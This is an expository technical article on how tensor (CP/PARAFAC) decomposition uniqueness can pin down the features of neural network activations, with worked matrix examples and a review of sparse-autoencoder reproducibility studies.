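# Tensor decomposition uniqueness as a way to identify features shared across trained models

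## Why one set of activations does not determine its features

Tensor decomposition means writing an array of numbers with three or more indices as a sum of simple terms. In one version of it, an array has only one such sum under known conditions. But a matrix, which has two indices, can be split into simple terms in infinitely many ways, and its numbers alone give no basis for choosing one. This difference matters for interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a trained neural network represents and computes, because researchers in the field usually start from a matrix.

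### The linear feature model

A neural network passes each input through a series of layers, and each layer computes one number per neuron, called the neuron's activation. Recording the activations of a layer with n neurons on N inputs gives a matrix X with N rows and n columns. Each row is a point in activation space, which has one axis per neuron.

Reading X one column at a time, with each column a neuron, sometimes works. For example, some neurons in image classifiers respond to curves of a particular orientation and to little else. But *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that in large language models it seems rare for a neuron to match one clean property of the input. Researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a direction in activation space together with a strength on each input. An old example comes from word embeddings, the vectors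 that a language model assigns to words. The vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction.

The working assumption is that features add up. If an input is written in French and mentions a dog, its activations are the French direction times some strength, plus the dog direction times some strength, plus whatever else is present. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) gives this a formal statement under its usual name, the linear representation hypothesis. In matrix form it reads

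X = Z Dᵀ

where Z has N rows and R columns and holds the strength of each of R features on each input, and D has n rows and R columns and holds the feature directions. Only the step from strengths to activations is linear here. Whether a text is in French is a very nonlinear function of its letters.

The linear model of features is an approximation with known exceptions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes language models that place the days of the week around a circle in a two-dimensional subspace, an arrangement that no single direction captures. Most feature-finding methods assume the linear form anyway.

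### Superposition

In X = Z Dᵀ, R can be larger than n. When a network represents more features than it has neurons, its features are in superposition. Elhage and colleagues studied this by training very small networks, including one that compressed five features into two dimensions and then reconstructed them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. It represented more than two when each feature was rarely active, using directions that were not all perpendicular.

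Overlap causes interference, meaning that a readout along one direction also picks up part of any other active feature that is not perpendicular to it. The interference is small if few features are active at once. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents superposition as a hypothesis about how a network with thousands of dimensions per layer can represent millions of distinct concepts.

How much superposition occurs in large trained networks is less certain. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is weak evidence of it, because rotation has the same effect. If two features each lie along a different neuron, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so the features are not in superposition. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much superposition and rotation each contribute in a trained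 model.

### One matrix, many sets of features

Suppose now that the linear model is exactly right, and that the only task left is to find Z and D from X. Take any invertible matrix T with R rows and R columns. Replace Z with ZT, and replace D with DT⁻ᵀ, where T⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of T. Then

(ZT)(DT⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = Z T T⁻¹ Dᵀ = Z Dᵀ = X.

The new strengths and directions reproduce every entry of X, so no measure of fit can distinguish them from the old ones. A larger sample of inputs doesn't help either, because the same T works however many rows X has. Psychologists encountered this problem long before researchers began interpreting neural networks, because factor analysis fits the same model to tables of measurements. They call it the rotation problem, although T can also stretch and shear.

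If T only reorders the features, or doubles a direction while halving its strengths, the features are still recognisably the same. Even apart from such changes, the activations leave R² − R numbers in T undetermined, which is 999,000 for a thousand features.

For example, suppose two inputs and two neurons give the activations X₁ = [[1, 2], [0, 1]], with one row per input. This matrix is the product of Z = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and Dᵀ = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]. It is also the product of the identity matrix and X₁ itself, which corresponds to T = [[1, −1], [0, 1]]. The table lists these two splits and two others, all of which reproduce X₁ (the last one up to rounding).

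| Split | Direction of feature 1 | Direction of feature 2 | Strengths on input 1 | Strengths on input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z and Dᵀ as above | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Identity times X₁ | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Each neuron as a feature | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 and 1 |
| Perpendicular components | (0.38, 0.92) | (0.92, −0.38) | 2.23 and 0.16 | 0.92 and −0.38 |

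The first three splits all include a feature with direction (0, 1), but its strength on input 1 is 1, 0 or 2 depending on the split. So even a correct direction is not enough to determine how strong a feature is on an input, or whether it is present at all, because its strength also depends on the other directions in the list.

In some parts of a network, the neurons, used in the third row, are clearly not the natural choice. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying a word embedding by any invertible matrix M, and the weights that follow by M⁻¹, gives an identical model with completely different axes. This doesn't work where a layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so the neuron axes do have a special status there. Features may then line up with those axes, but often they don't.

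If there are no more features than neurons (R ≤ n), and the columns of Z and of D are linearly independent, then any other exact split into R features is ZT and DT⁻ᵀ for some invertible T. Superposition, where features outnumber neurons, adds another ambiguity because the strengths are not determined even when the directions are known. Shi and colleagues give the example of three unit directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The directions sum to zero, so an input with all three features equally active has the same activations as an input with none.

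### Why principal component analysis does not settle it

Principal component analysis (PCA) does return a single answer, up to the sign of each component, as long as no two components have equal variance. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest variation among those perpendicular to the first, and so on.

PCA gives a unique answer because it imposes conditions that do not depend on the data. It requires the R directions to be perpendicular to one another, which is R(R − 1)/2 conditions, and the columns of strengths to be perpendicular as well, which is another R(R − 1)/2. These R² − R conditions are exactly enough to fix the free numbers in T. The last row of the table shows the result of the singular value decomposition, which is PCA without first subtracting the column means. If the first row holds the true features, their directions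 are 45 degrees apart, so a method that only returns perpendicular directions cannot find them.

In their review *PARAFAC*, Harshman and Lundy (1994) call such restrictions "mathematically convenient but empirically implausible, or, at best, arbitrary". They argue that uniqueness is informative only if the condition that produces it reflects something we expect of the process behind the data.

*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* found that, across many sets of brain recordings, the directions encoding different task variables were sometimes far from perpendicular. It therefore dropped the perpendicularity requirement that earlier versions of the method had included as a desirable property. In a network with n neurons, at most n directions can be mutually perpendicular, so a network in superposition, which has more features than neurons, cannot give every feature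 a perpendicular direction. Sparsity, the assumption that few features are active on any one input, is a more plausible basis for choosing how to split activations into features, and most current methods rely on it.

### Why interpreters need a unique answer

Researchers who interpret networks need to remove the freedom in T because the intended uses of features depend on having the right ones. Some researchers hope to list every feature in a model and then check a safety property against the list, such as that the model will never lie. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that this hope seems to presuppose a unique, objective decomposition. Without one, a check can pass on one list and fail on another that fits equally well. For example, a monitor watching the (0, 1) feature in the table would raise an alarm on input 1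 under the first split but not under the second. Researchers also can't simply pick the split whose features are easiest to describe. Shi and colleagues recount an experiment on the language model BERT in which people looked at the sentences that most strongly activated a given direction. They found a coherent pattern for 80% of the model's own coordinates and 82% of random directions. Comparing two networks is even harder, because a feature that appears in only one list may reflect a real difference between the networks or just a different T.

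This problem occurs in practice. Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary of directions, on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. With dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, two runs shared only 30% of their features. They attribute some of that disagreement to another source, the many local optima of the training objective. But *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports something that looks very much like T. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of the smaller model GPT-2. Many features recurred in nearly every run. A smaller group recurred in almost none, but the subspace it spanned was largely the same across runs. They interpret this to mean that each run produces a different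 basis for the same region of activation space. The unstable features had little individual effect on the model's predictions, so the damage in this case may be modest.

### Adding a third mode

The central proposal is to collect several activation matrices and analyse them together. In data analysis, a tensor is an array with any number of indices, each called a mode, so a vector has one mode and a matrix has two. The textbook chapter *Tensors and Their Subparts* gives the example of a three-mode tensor containing recordings from 43 neurons of a monkey, at 200 time steps, in 88 trials. Fixing the trial gives a neuron-by-time matrix, called a frontal slice.

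For artificial networks, the first mode is inputs and the second is neurons. The third could be models, checkpoints (copies of one network saved at different points in training), or prompts (e.g. different instructions placed before the same set of texts). If the third mode has K entries, the slices are K activation matrices X₁, X₂, …, X_K, all of the same size.

The decomposition of interest is called CP, after the names CANDECOMP and PARAFAC that two groups gave it independently in 1970. It adds one more set of weights to the linear feature model. Entry (i, j, k) of the tensor is

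X_ijk = Σ_r Z_ir D_jr C_kr

where the sum runs over the features r = 1, …, R. Each term is the product of three numbers: the strength of feature r on input i, its component along neuron j, and its weight in model k. A tensor made of only one such term has rank one, and the rank of a tensor is the smallest R that reproduces it exactly. Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025), in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, also write the same formula slice by slice:

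X_k = Z diag(c_k) Dᵀ

where c_k is row k of C, and diag(c_k) is the matrix with those R weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The slice form assumes that every model has the same Z and the same D. A model can scale a feature uniformly or switch it off, but it cannot change which inputs activate the feature or the feature's direction. This is a strong assumption for separately trained networks, whose neurons are not even in matching order. It is more plausible for nearby checkpoints of a single network.

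In this notation, a shared feature is a component with a non-zero weight in every model. Suppose three models have the weights c₁ = (1, 1), c₂ = (2, 1) and c₃ = (0, 1). All three share the second feature. The first feature is twice as strong in model 2 as in model 1, and is absent from model 3.

Stacking matrices into a tensor does not by itself make their decomposition unique. Borsoi and colleagues note that the Tucker decomposition, which generalises CP by letting every component in one mode interact with every component in the others, is no more unique than a matrix factorisation. Any gain in uniqueness has to come from the diagonal matrix in the middle of the slice formula. The psychologist Raymond Cattell argued in 1944 that there should be a gain if the same factors appear in two datasets in different proportions. With one slice, every invertible T gives an equally good answer. The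 remaining questions are whether requiring the same Z and D for every model, checkpoint or prompt rules out every T except reorderings and rescalings, and whether the activations of real networks are close enough to this form for the answer to apply to them.

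## What makes features recoverable from a single model

PCA removes the freedom in T by requiring perpendicular directions. Some more plausible assumptions also remove it, so a single matrix is not always ambiguous. The common ones are that the strengths of different features are statistically independent, that strengths and directions have no negative entries, and that few features are active at once. How much a third mode adds depends on how well these assumptions identify the features without it.

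### Independence and non-negativity

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for the T that makes the columns of ZT statistically independent. Suppose two features each have strength +1 or −1 on any input, with equal probability and independently of each other. The four possible pairs of strengths form the corners of a square. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (√2, 0), (0, √2), (−√2, 0) and (0, −√2). The new strengths are still uncorrelated, so PCA cannot distinguish them from the old ones. But whenever one is non-zero the other is zero, so they are not independent, and ICA excludes this T. In general, requiring independence excludes everything except reorderings and rescalings of the features, as long as at most one feature has a Gaussian distribution. This condition is needed because two independent Gaussian features of equal variance have the same joint distribution after any rotation.

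The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why ICA may not suit activations. Classical ICA assumes as many features as neurons, which excludes superposition. It also assumes that features are independent, but real features may well depend on one another. An early comparison found that ICA was no more interpretable than sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but Liu and Han (2026) reported comparable performance and attributed the earlier result to unsuitable implementations.

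Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires every entry of Z and D to be zero or positive. For the small matrix X₁ = [[1, 2], [0, 1]], this rules out only one of the four exact splits in the table above, the one with perpendicular components. The answer becomes unique if we also assume separability, which means that each feature is the only active one on at least one input. The two rows of X₁ must then be the feature directions, (1, 2) and (0, 1), up to scale. If the true directions were (1, 1) and (0, 1), however, separability would be false, and assuming it would make NMF return a unique but wrong answer.

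Activations are often negative, so most work that applies NMF to neural networks uses semi-NMF, which requires the strengths to be nonnegative but lets the directions have negative entries. Barez and colleagues report that semi-NMF features were competitive with SAE features in small evaluations, and that there are still few large comparisons.

### Sparsity when the directions are known

Sparsity can make features recoverable even when they outnumber neurons. An input's code z lists the strength of each feature on that input, and the code is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are non-zero. In the easier version of the problem, we already know D and only need to find z from the activations x = Dz.

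The relevant property of D is its spark, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. All k-sparse codes are unique exactly when

spark(D) > 2k.

To see why, suppose two k-sparse codes z and z′ give the same activations. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. If z and z′ differed, those entries would pick out 2k or fewer linearly dependent columns, which the condition excludes. Conversely, if some 2k or fewer columns are dependent, a weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, equals zero. Moving half of the terms to the other side gives two different k-sparse codes with the same activations.

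The three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have a spark of 3, since any two are independent but all three sum to zero. Codes are therefore unique if at most one feature is active. They are not unique with two active, because features 1 and 2 at strength 1 give the same activations as feature 3 at strength −1. Adding the assumption that strengths cannot be negative rules out the second code and makes codes with up to two active features unique.

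With n neurons, any n + 1 directions are dependent, so the spark is at most n + 1 and k can be at most n/2. The spark minus one is the k-rank of D, which also appears in uniqueness theorems for tensors. Computing the spark of a large dictionary is impractical because it can require checking a huge number of sets of columns. The spark also does not account for noise, so two directions a hundredth of a degree apart count as independent, although they would be hard to tell apart in real data.

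Mutual coherence is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine between two different columns of D, written μ. Any set of fewer than 1 + 1/μ columns is independent, because each diagonal entry in the matrix of their pairwise cosines is 1, which is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Codes are therefore unique if k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. This guarantee is often too weak to be useful. For 4,096 features and 768 neurons, which are realistic sizes for a small language model, the Welch bound implies that μ is at least 0.0325 however the directions are arranged. The guarantee then covers at most 15 active features, and SAEs of this size often use 40 or more.

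The restricted isometry property (RIP) takes noise into account. D satisfies it at level δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z, so that D roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes. Suppose this holds for all 2k-sparse vectors with δ below 1. Then D cannot send any of them to zero except zero itself, which means that spark(D) > 2k. There is also a bound on errors. If two k-sparse codes both reproduce x to within ε, their reconstructions differ by at most 2ε, so the codes differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ). But nobody can check RIP directly on a large dictionary. A dictionary of 4,096 features has more than 10⁹⁶ different sets of 40.

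### Learning the directions as well

In practice D is unknown too. Sparsity can still determine it if features occur in enough different combinations. Suppose at most two features are active at once. Inputs with features A and B fill a plane in activation space, and inputs with A and C fill another. If spark(D) is greater than 4, these planes meet only along the direction of A. Given enough such pairs, every feature's direction lies where two planes meet, and a T that mixed the features would make many codes less sparse.

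If A and B always occur together, the data determine only the plane that A and B span, and any two directions in that plane fit the data equally well. The number of inputs also matters, unlike in the case without assumptions. X₁ has only two inputs, so treating each input as its own feature gives perfectly sparse codes, whatever the true features are.

All of this assumes that x = Dz. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) ask when training would produce such activations. In their model, each input is an invertible and possibly very nonlinear function of underlying variables called latents. A network learns to predict labels, and the log-odds between any two labels are linear in the latents. The labels may depend on only p linear combinations of the latents, where p is smaller than the number of latents.

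If the layer has at least p neurons, every global minimum of the training loss makes its activations linear in the latents, apart from a component that the output ignores. At the minimum, the network's probabilities equal the true ones, so their log-odds are also equal. The network's log-odds are linear in the activations and the true log-odds are linear in the latents, so the activations must be linear in the latents, apart from the ignored component. With fewer than p neurons, the network cannot match the probabilities, and the best encoder is generally nonlinear. A test with p set to 8 compared linear and nonlinear encoders with between 2 and 10 neurons. The nonlinear encoder always fitted better below 8 neurons, and both fitted almost perfectly from 8 upwards.

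Linear recovery still leaves a linear map T to remove. One of their theorems uses non-negativity to remove it when there are exactly as many neurons as latents. If latents and activations are non-negative and training favours small activations, each neuron ends up representing exactly one latent. This happens because, at a fixed variance, a neuron that mixes two non-negative latents has a larger mean square, since the product of the two is never negative. In simulations with five latents, three of ten runs came close to this solution within a million training steps, and all ten did with enough weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Giving the latents random signs almost completely removed the alignment between neurons and latents.

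Another theorem covers the case of more latents than neurons. It assumes that the latents are k-sparse, that the matrix forming the p combinations has spark above 2k, and that there are at least p neurons. The map the network learns from latents to activations then has the same spark, so each input has only one possible k-sparse code. Zhou and Klindt tested this by compressing 16 latents into 8 neurons. Given the learned map, a sparse solver recovered the latents almost perfectly when one, two or three were active, while ordinary least squares explained only about half of their variance. When dictionary learning had to find the map as well, which is the harder problem SAEs face, the average correlation with the true latents was about 0.86 with one active latent and notably lower with more.

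The theorem holds under superposition only because the labels depend on 8 combinations of the 16 latents. If a task depended on all 16 separately, 8 neurons would be too few and even the linear relation would generally fail. The proofs also assume that the classifier has reached the global minimum of its loss and that the latents are sparse.

Under the theory, if two networks recover the same latents, a neuron that isolates a latent in one should have a counterpart in the other. Zhou and Klindt compared four image networks and found that neurons with higher interpretability scores had closer matches in all twelve ordered pairs. The pattern was weaker in three small language models. In recordings from two macaques, the correlations were positive but not statistically significant.

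In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on real language models using known concepts. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained several types of SAE on the activations of two models. The SAEs recovered the concepts up to a linear transformation, which leaves T undetermined. Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A simple classifier generally needed about ten of them before its accuracy levelled off.

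### Stable directions with unstable strengths

Most SAE researchers have no known concepts to compare against, so they usually test whether two training runs agree. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data give approximately the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. They prove that agreement on the dictionary does not guarantee agreement on the codes.

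The counterexample has two perpendicular directions, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two more in the same plane, such as (2, 1) and (1, 2), ignoring the scaling to unit length. The point (3, 3) is the sum of 3 times each of the first two directions, and also the sum of the last two. One encoder can therefore use the first pair throughout and another the second pair, with identical reconstructions and no active feature in common. The dictionary violates the spark condition because its spark is 3, and unique codes with two active features would require at least 5. The theorem proves that such dictionaries exist but does not show that training produces them.

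Nelson and colleagues prove a positive result by relaxing RIP so that it applies only to the combined set of features that two actual inputs activate. Researchers can estimate this approximate version from samples. Suppose that two SAEs satisfy it, reconstruct almost every input to within a small error, and use their features in sufficiently varied combinations. Then their dictionaries and codes agree up to order and sign, and the remaining differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. While formalising the proof in Lean, they found that one of their original assumptions was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one. The result applies only to inputs like those in the training data, and two SAEs that agree may both have learned features that differ from those that generated the activations.

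They then modified the standard TopK SAE, which keeps the k largest strengths on each input and sets the rest to zero. First, they let strengths be negative, so the dictionary no longer needs separate features for opposite directions. Next, they added a penalty that pushes the dictionary towards the approximate RIP. Finally, they replaced the usual one-step encoder with one that refines its code over five steps. They trained each version with several seeds, matched the features of each pair of runs by cosine similarity, and computed the overlap in active features. The overlap is 1 if both runs activate the same features on every input, and 0 if they share no active features on any input.

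| Version of the SAE | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M (language) | DINOv2 (vision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.519 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.524 |
| Also with isometry penalty | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.585 |
| Also with five-step encoder | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.356 |

On synthetic data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the full set of changes made the codes almost perfectly reproducible. Results on the real models were less encouraging. On Pythia-160M, the whole gain came from allowing negative strengths, and the five-step encoder did worse than the baseline even though it reconstructed the activations most accurately. The penalty motivated by the theory helped on the vision model but hurt on the language model. It may still have improved the language model's dictionaries, because it raised the codes' overlap from 0.398 to 0.472 when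 a separate sparse solver computed them. Nelson and colleagues suspect that most of the remaining instability comes from optimisation.

### Retraining with a new seed

Other researchers have measured agreement between seeds by comparing only the directions of features. The best-known figure comes from Paulo and Belrose's 2025 study, in which 70% of features differed between runs. They matched features one-to-one, giving each feature a different partner and choosing the pairs that made the two dictionaries as similar as possible overall.

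In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) found far less agreement, with only 1.1 to 3.9% of features matching between seeds. They studied pruning, which sets a fraction of a model's weights to zero, in three language models with one to two billion parameters. They counted two features as a match only if each was the other's nearest neighbour and their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

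Yet 50 to 80% of features matched between an original model and a lightly pruned copy. Borobia and colleagues conclude that this higher rate reflects real effects of pruning rather than noise in SAE training. But their comparisons used seed 0 as the reference, apparently for both models, which would mean that both dictionaries started from the same random directions. If training moved many of those directions only slightly, they would match no matter what the models had in common. This would also explain why rare features survived pruning best, since they receive few training updates. After magnitude pruning of 30% of the weights in Gemma 3, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, against 15% of the most frequent fifth. Using a different seed for each model's dictionary would avoid this problem.

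Gerasimov and colleagues got a much higher figure than either of these studies in their 96 runs on GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring if any feature in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it, even if several features shared the same match. By this rule, the average feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs.

They also reproduced their main finding, unstable features within stable subspaces, using synthetic data with known features. They generated 80 features in general directions in a 32-dimensional space and 20 more that all lay in one plane, with 8 features active at a time. The 80 recurred in nearly every run, but the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. Any three directions in a plane are dependent, so the spark of this dictionary is at most 3, far below the 17 that would guarantee unique codes. The instability was still mostly confined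 to the plane, which shows that violating the spark condition does not make every feature unrecoverable.

The same study offers some support for the theory on real activations. Unique codes become harder to guarantee as k increases. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised k from 32 to 80, the share of features that almost never recurred rose from 5.3% to 11.8%. More training data reduced this share at first, but it levelled off at about 8% with 10 billion tokens.

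One source of instability is easy to remove. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examines ten language models in which a few extremely large activation values put 70 to 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component. A sparse autoencoder could reproduce this component with a single feature pointing in that direction, or with several features that point partly along it and whose other parts cancel. TopK limits how many features are active but not how strong they are, so it doesn't favor any of these solutions, and each run learns a different set of features.

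These features dominate rankings of importance, meaning how much deleting a feature worsens the model's predictions. In the five models with the clearest effect, only 5–11% of the 50 most important features recurred in another run, compared with 47–63% of the whole dictionary. Most of these features' apparent importance comes from the cancellation. In four models, deleting only the part of a feature outside the first principal component did 88–100% as much damage as deleting the whole feature.

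Delisle and Tan then removed the first principal component before training the SAE and added it back to the output. Across all the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. On GPT-2, keeping the component but penalising the total strength of the active features gave a similar improvement, because the penalty favours one well-aligned feature over several oblique ones. The recurrence rate for whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68%, so the correction changes which features rank as important much more than it stabilises the dictionary. This result is also compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features matter little on average, because the features responsible make up only about 1% of a dictionary.

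The percentages from these studies measure different things:

| Study | Models and dictionary size | Rule for a match | Features shared between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 features | One-to-one pairing | About 30% |
| Borobia and colleagues | Three models, 8 features per neuron | Mutual nearest neighbours, cosine at least 0.7 | 1.1–3.9% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 features | Best cosine at least 0.7, repeats allowed | About 75% on average |
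| Delisle and Tan, whole dictionary | Five models, 4 features per neuron | Best cosine at least 0.7, repeats allowed | 47–63% |
| Delisle and Tan, top 50 | The same five models | Best cosine at least 0.7, repeats allowed | 5–11% |

A mutual match is harder to achieve than a one-way match, so the second row would be lower than the third even for dictionary pairs of equal quality. The matching rule probably doesn't explain most of the gap, though, because Gerasimov and colleagues got almost the same set of matched features when they switched to one-to-one matching. The training differed far more. Gerasimov and colleagues used a billion tokens per SAE, while Borobia and colleagues used 1.5 million. The studies also differ in models, layers, sparsity and what a new seed changes. For Gerasimov and colleagues it changed only the starting weights, but for Delisle and Tan it usually changed the order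 of the training data too. The rise from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models cannot be compared with the 30% reported by Paulo and Belrose, because it concerns 50 selected features per model rather than a whole dictionary.

High agreement on directions would not be enough to show that features are recoverable. In the standard SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, matched directions had an average cosine of 0.81, but the overlap in which features were active was only 0.40.

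## How a third axis fixes the features

Independence, non-negativity and sparsity are assumptions about how features behave within one set of activations. Another way to choose among the possible splits is to compare two sets of activations and look at what changes. The idea comes from factor analysis, where factors correspond to features. Cattell (1944), in *"Parallel Proportional Profiles" and Other Principles for Determining the Choice of Factors by Rotation*, reviewed seven ways of solving the rotation problem and argued that this was the most fundamental.

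### Parallel proportional profiles

Finding the same factors in two studies is not enough to show that they are the right ones. If both studies give the same tests to similar people, their correlation matrices differ only by sampling error, so any rotation that is possible in one is possible in the other. *Foundations of the PARAFAC Procedure* (Harshman, 1970) quotes Cattell, who called this kind of agreement "an empty challenge", and adds that a rotation rule can be wrong and still give consistent results, because it may distort the same underlying structure in the same way each time. The same applies to retraining a sparse autoencoder with a new seed. Both runs use the same X, so their agreement shows that the training procedure is consistent but adds no information about T.

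Cattell required the second dataset to contain the same factors at different strengths. Suppose hunger and thirst both affect a set of measurements on rats, and hunger matters twice as much in the second group as in the first. The hunger part of every measurement should then double. A mixture of hunger and thirst would not scale evenly across the measurements, because its two parts would change by different amounts.

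Harshman recounts the first attempt to use this method on data from real rats, a 1954 study in which food deprivation varied more in one group and water deprivation in the other. Cattell doubted that the method had given a meaningful solution, whereas simple structure, an older rule that tries to explain each measurement with as few factors as possible, had produced drives that were easy to recognise. Cattell's procedure also worked only for perpendicular factors, and it started from correlations, which rescale each dataset separately and so disturb the proportions.

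Harshman built the idea into the model itself, fitting the formula X_k = Z diag(c_k) Dᵀ directly to the measurements, with any number of datasets and no restriction on the angles between factors. In the same year Carroll and Chang (1970), in *Analysis of Individual Differences in Multidimensional Scaling*, reached the same formula through research on similarity judgements. They assumed that people compare things along a common set of dimensions but weight the dimensions differently, so one person comparing cars might care mostly about size and another about price. After a conversion from distances to scalar products, the judgements of person k form a matrix Z diag(w_k) Zᵀ, where w_k holds that person's weights. Harshman reports that Carroll and Chang had no proof of uniqueness, but that in essentially every case they could interpret the dimensions without rotation.

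### Solving for the features from two slices

Let X₁ and X₂ be the activations of two models on the same inputs, with

X₁ = Z diag(c₁) Dᵀ and X₂ = Z diag(c₂) Dᵀ.

For now, assume that there are as many inputs and neurons as features, that Z and D are invertible, and that no weight in c₁ is zero. The inverse of X₁ is then D⁻ᵀ diag(c₁)⁻¹ Z⁻¹. Multiplying X₂ by it makes the directions cancel:

X₂X₁⁻¹ = Z diag(c₂) Dᵀ D⁻ᵀ diag(c₁)⁻¹ Z⁻¹ = Z diag(c₂/c₁) Z⁻¹.

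Here c₂/c₁ is the list of ratios λ_r, each giving the weight of feature r in model 2 divided by its weight in model 1. Now multiply both sides by Z from the right and read off column r, which is the list z_r of the feature's strengths on all inputs:

(X₂X₁⁻¹) z_r = λ_r z_r.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the amount of stretching is its eigenvalue. So the strengths of each feature form an eigenvector of X₂X₁⁻¹, which we can compute from the activations alone. Once we have Z, Z⁻¹X₁ gives the directions, up to scale.

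In the example from the opening section, X₁ = [[1, 2], [0, 1]]. Let the second model's activations be X₂ = [[2, 2.5], [0, 0.5]]. Then

X₂X₁⁻¹ = [[2, 2.5], [0, 0.5]] × [[1, −2], [0, 1]] = [[2, −1.5], [0, 0.5]].

The eigenvalues are 2 and 0.5, with eigenvectors (1, 0) and (1, 1). One feature is therefore active only on input 1 and twice as strong in model 2. The other is equally active on both inputs and half as strong in model 2. The feature directions are (1, 1) and (0, 1), which match the first of the four splits in the earlier table.

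With X₁ alone, all four splits were equally good, but X₂ leaves only one. For example, in the split that treats each input as its own feature, input 1 activates only one feature, so its activations could only grow or shrink along a fixed line. Instead they go from (1, 2) to (2, 2.5), which is not on that line. The monitor for the (0, 1) feature now also has a definite answer, because that feature is active on input 1 in both models.

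Moving from model 1 to model 2 doubles each point's component along (1, 1) and halves its component along (0, 1). Points on those two lines stay on them, and all other points change direction from the origin, as when (1, 0) moves to (2, 1.5). So the change is pure stretching along only one pair of axes.

Harshman (1972), in *Determination and Proof of Minimum Uniqueness Conditions for PARAFAC1*, proves the general result by working out which T survive. Suppose that ZT also reproduces both slices, with ratios μ₁, …, μ_R of its own. Equating the two expressions for X₂X₁⁻¹ gives

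T⁻¹ diag(λ) = diag(μ) T⁻¹.

If t is the entry in row a and column b of T⁻¹, the equation requires tλ_b = μ_a t, so t can be non-zero only if λ_b = μ_a. Two non-zero entries in the same row would therefore mean that two features have the same ratio. If all the ratios differ, each row of T⁻¹ has exactly one non-zero entry, and T can only reorder and rescale the features.

The proof requires linearly independent columns in Z and in D, non-zero weights in both models, and a different percentage change for every feature. The matrices do not have to be square, and the features do not have to be sparse, statistically independent, non-negative or perpendicular.

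But D can have linearly independent columns only if there are no more features than neurons, so the theorem excludes superposition. Harshman had already seen signs that this limit came from the proof rather than the model. In tests on artificial data in 1970, the program recovered 10 factors from an array with 8 entries in each mode, although no slice of such an array can have rank above 8. Kruskal's 1977 theorem, the subject of the next section, covers cases like this.

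### Features that change together stay mixed

Suppose instead that both features are twice as strong in model 2, so that X₂ = 2X₁ = [[2, 4], [0, 2]]. Then X₂X₁⁻¹ = [[2, 0], [0, 2]], which doubles every vector, so every nonzero vector is an eigenvector. All four splits in the table fit both models, so stacking the models doesn't help identify the features.

With more than two models, no single pair of models has to separate all the features. Take three features with weights (1, 1, 1) in model 1, (2, 2, 1) in model 2 and (2, 1, 1) in model 3. Models 1 and 2 cannot separate the first feature from the second, models 1 and 3 cannot separate the second from the third, and models 2 and 3 cannot separate the first from the third. All three models together separate all three features. If the columns of Z and of D are linearly independent, the models together separate all the features as long as no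 two features have proportional weights across the models.

If two features do have proportional weights, adding models with the same proportions doesn't help. Ten Berge and Sidiropoulos (2002), in *On Uniqueness in CANDECOMP/PARAFAC*, give a short argument for this. Let the second feature's weight be s times the first's in every model. Together the two features contribute

c_k1 (z₁d₁ᵀ + s z₂d₂ᵀ)

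to slice k. The matrix in brackets is the same in every model, so the stack contains many copies of one matrix, and one matrix can be split in infinitely many ways. The same argument applies if two features have proportional strengths or proportional directions.

When some features change together, the decomposition fails to separate only those features. Harshman generated data from four factors over five occasions. Three of them grew in step, from 0.333 to 1.667, while the fourth mostly shrank. The program recovered the fourth factor exactly from every starting point. It returned a different mixture of the other three each time, but got their common growth pattern right.

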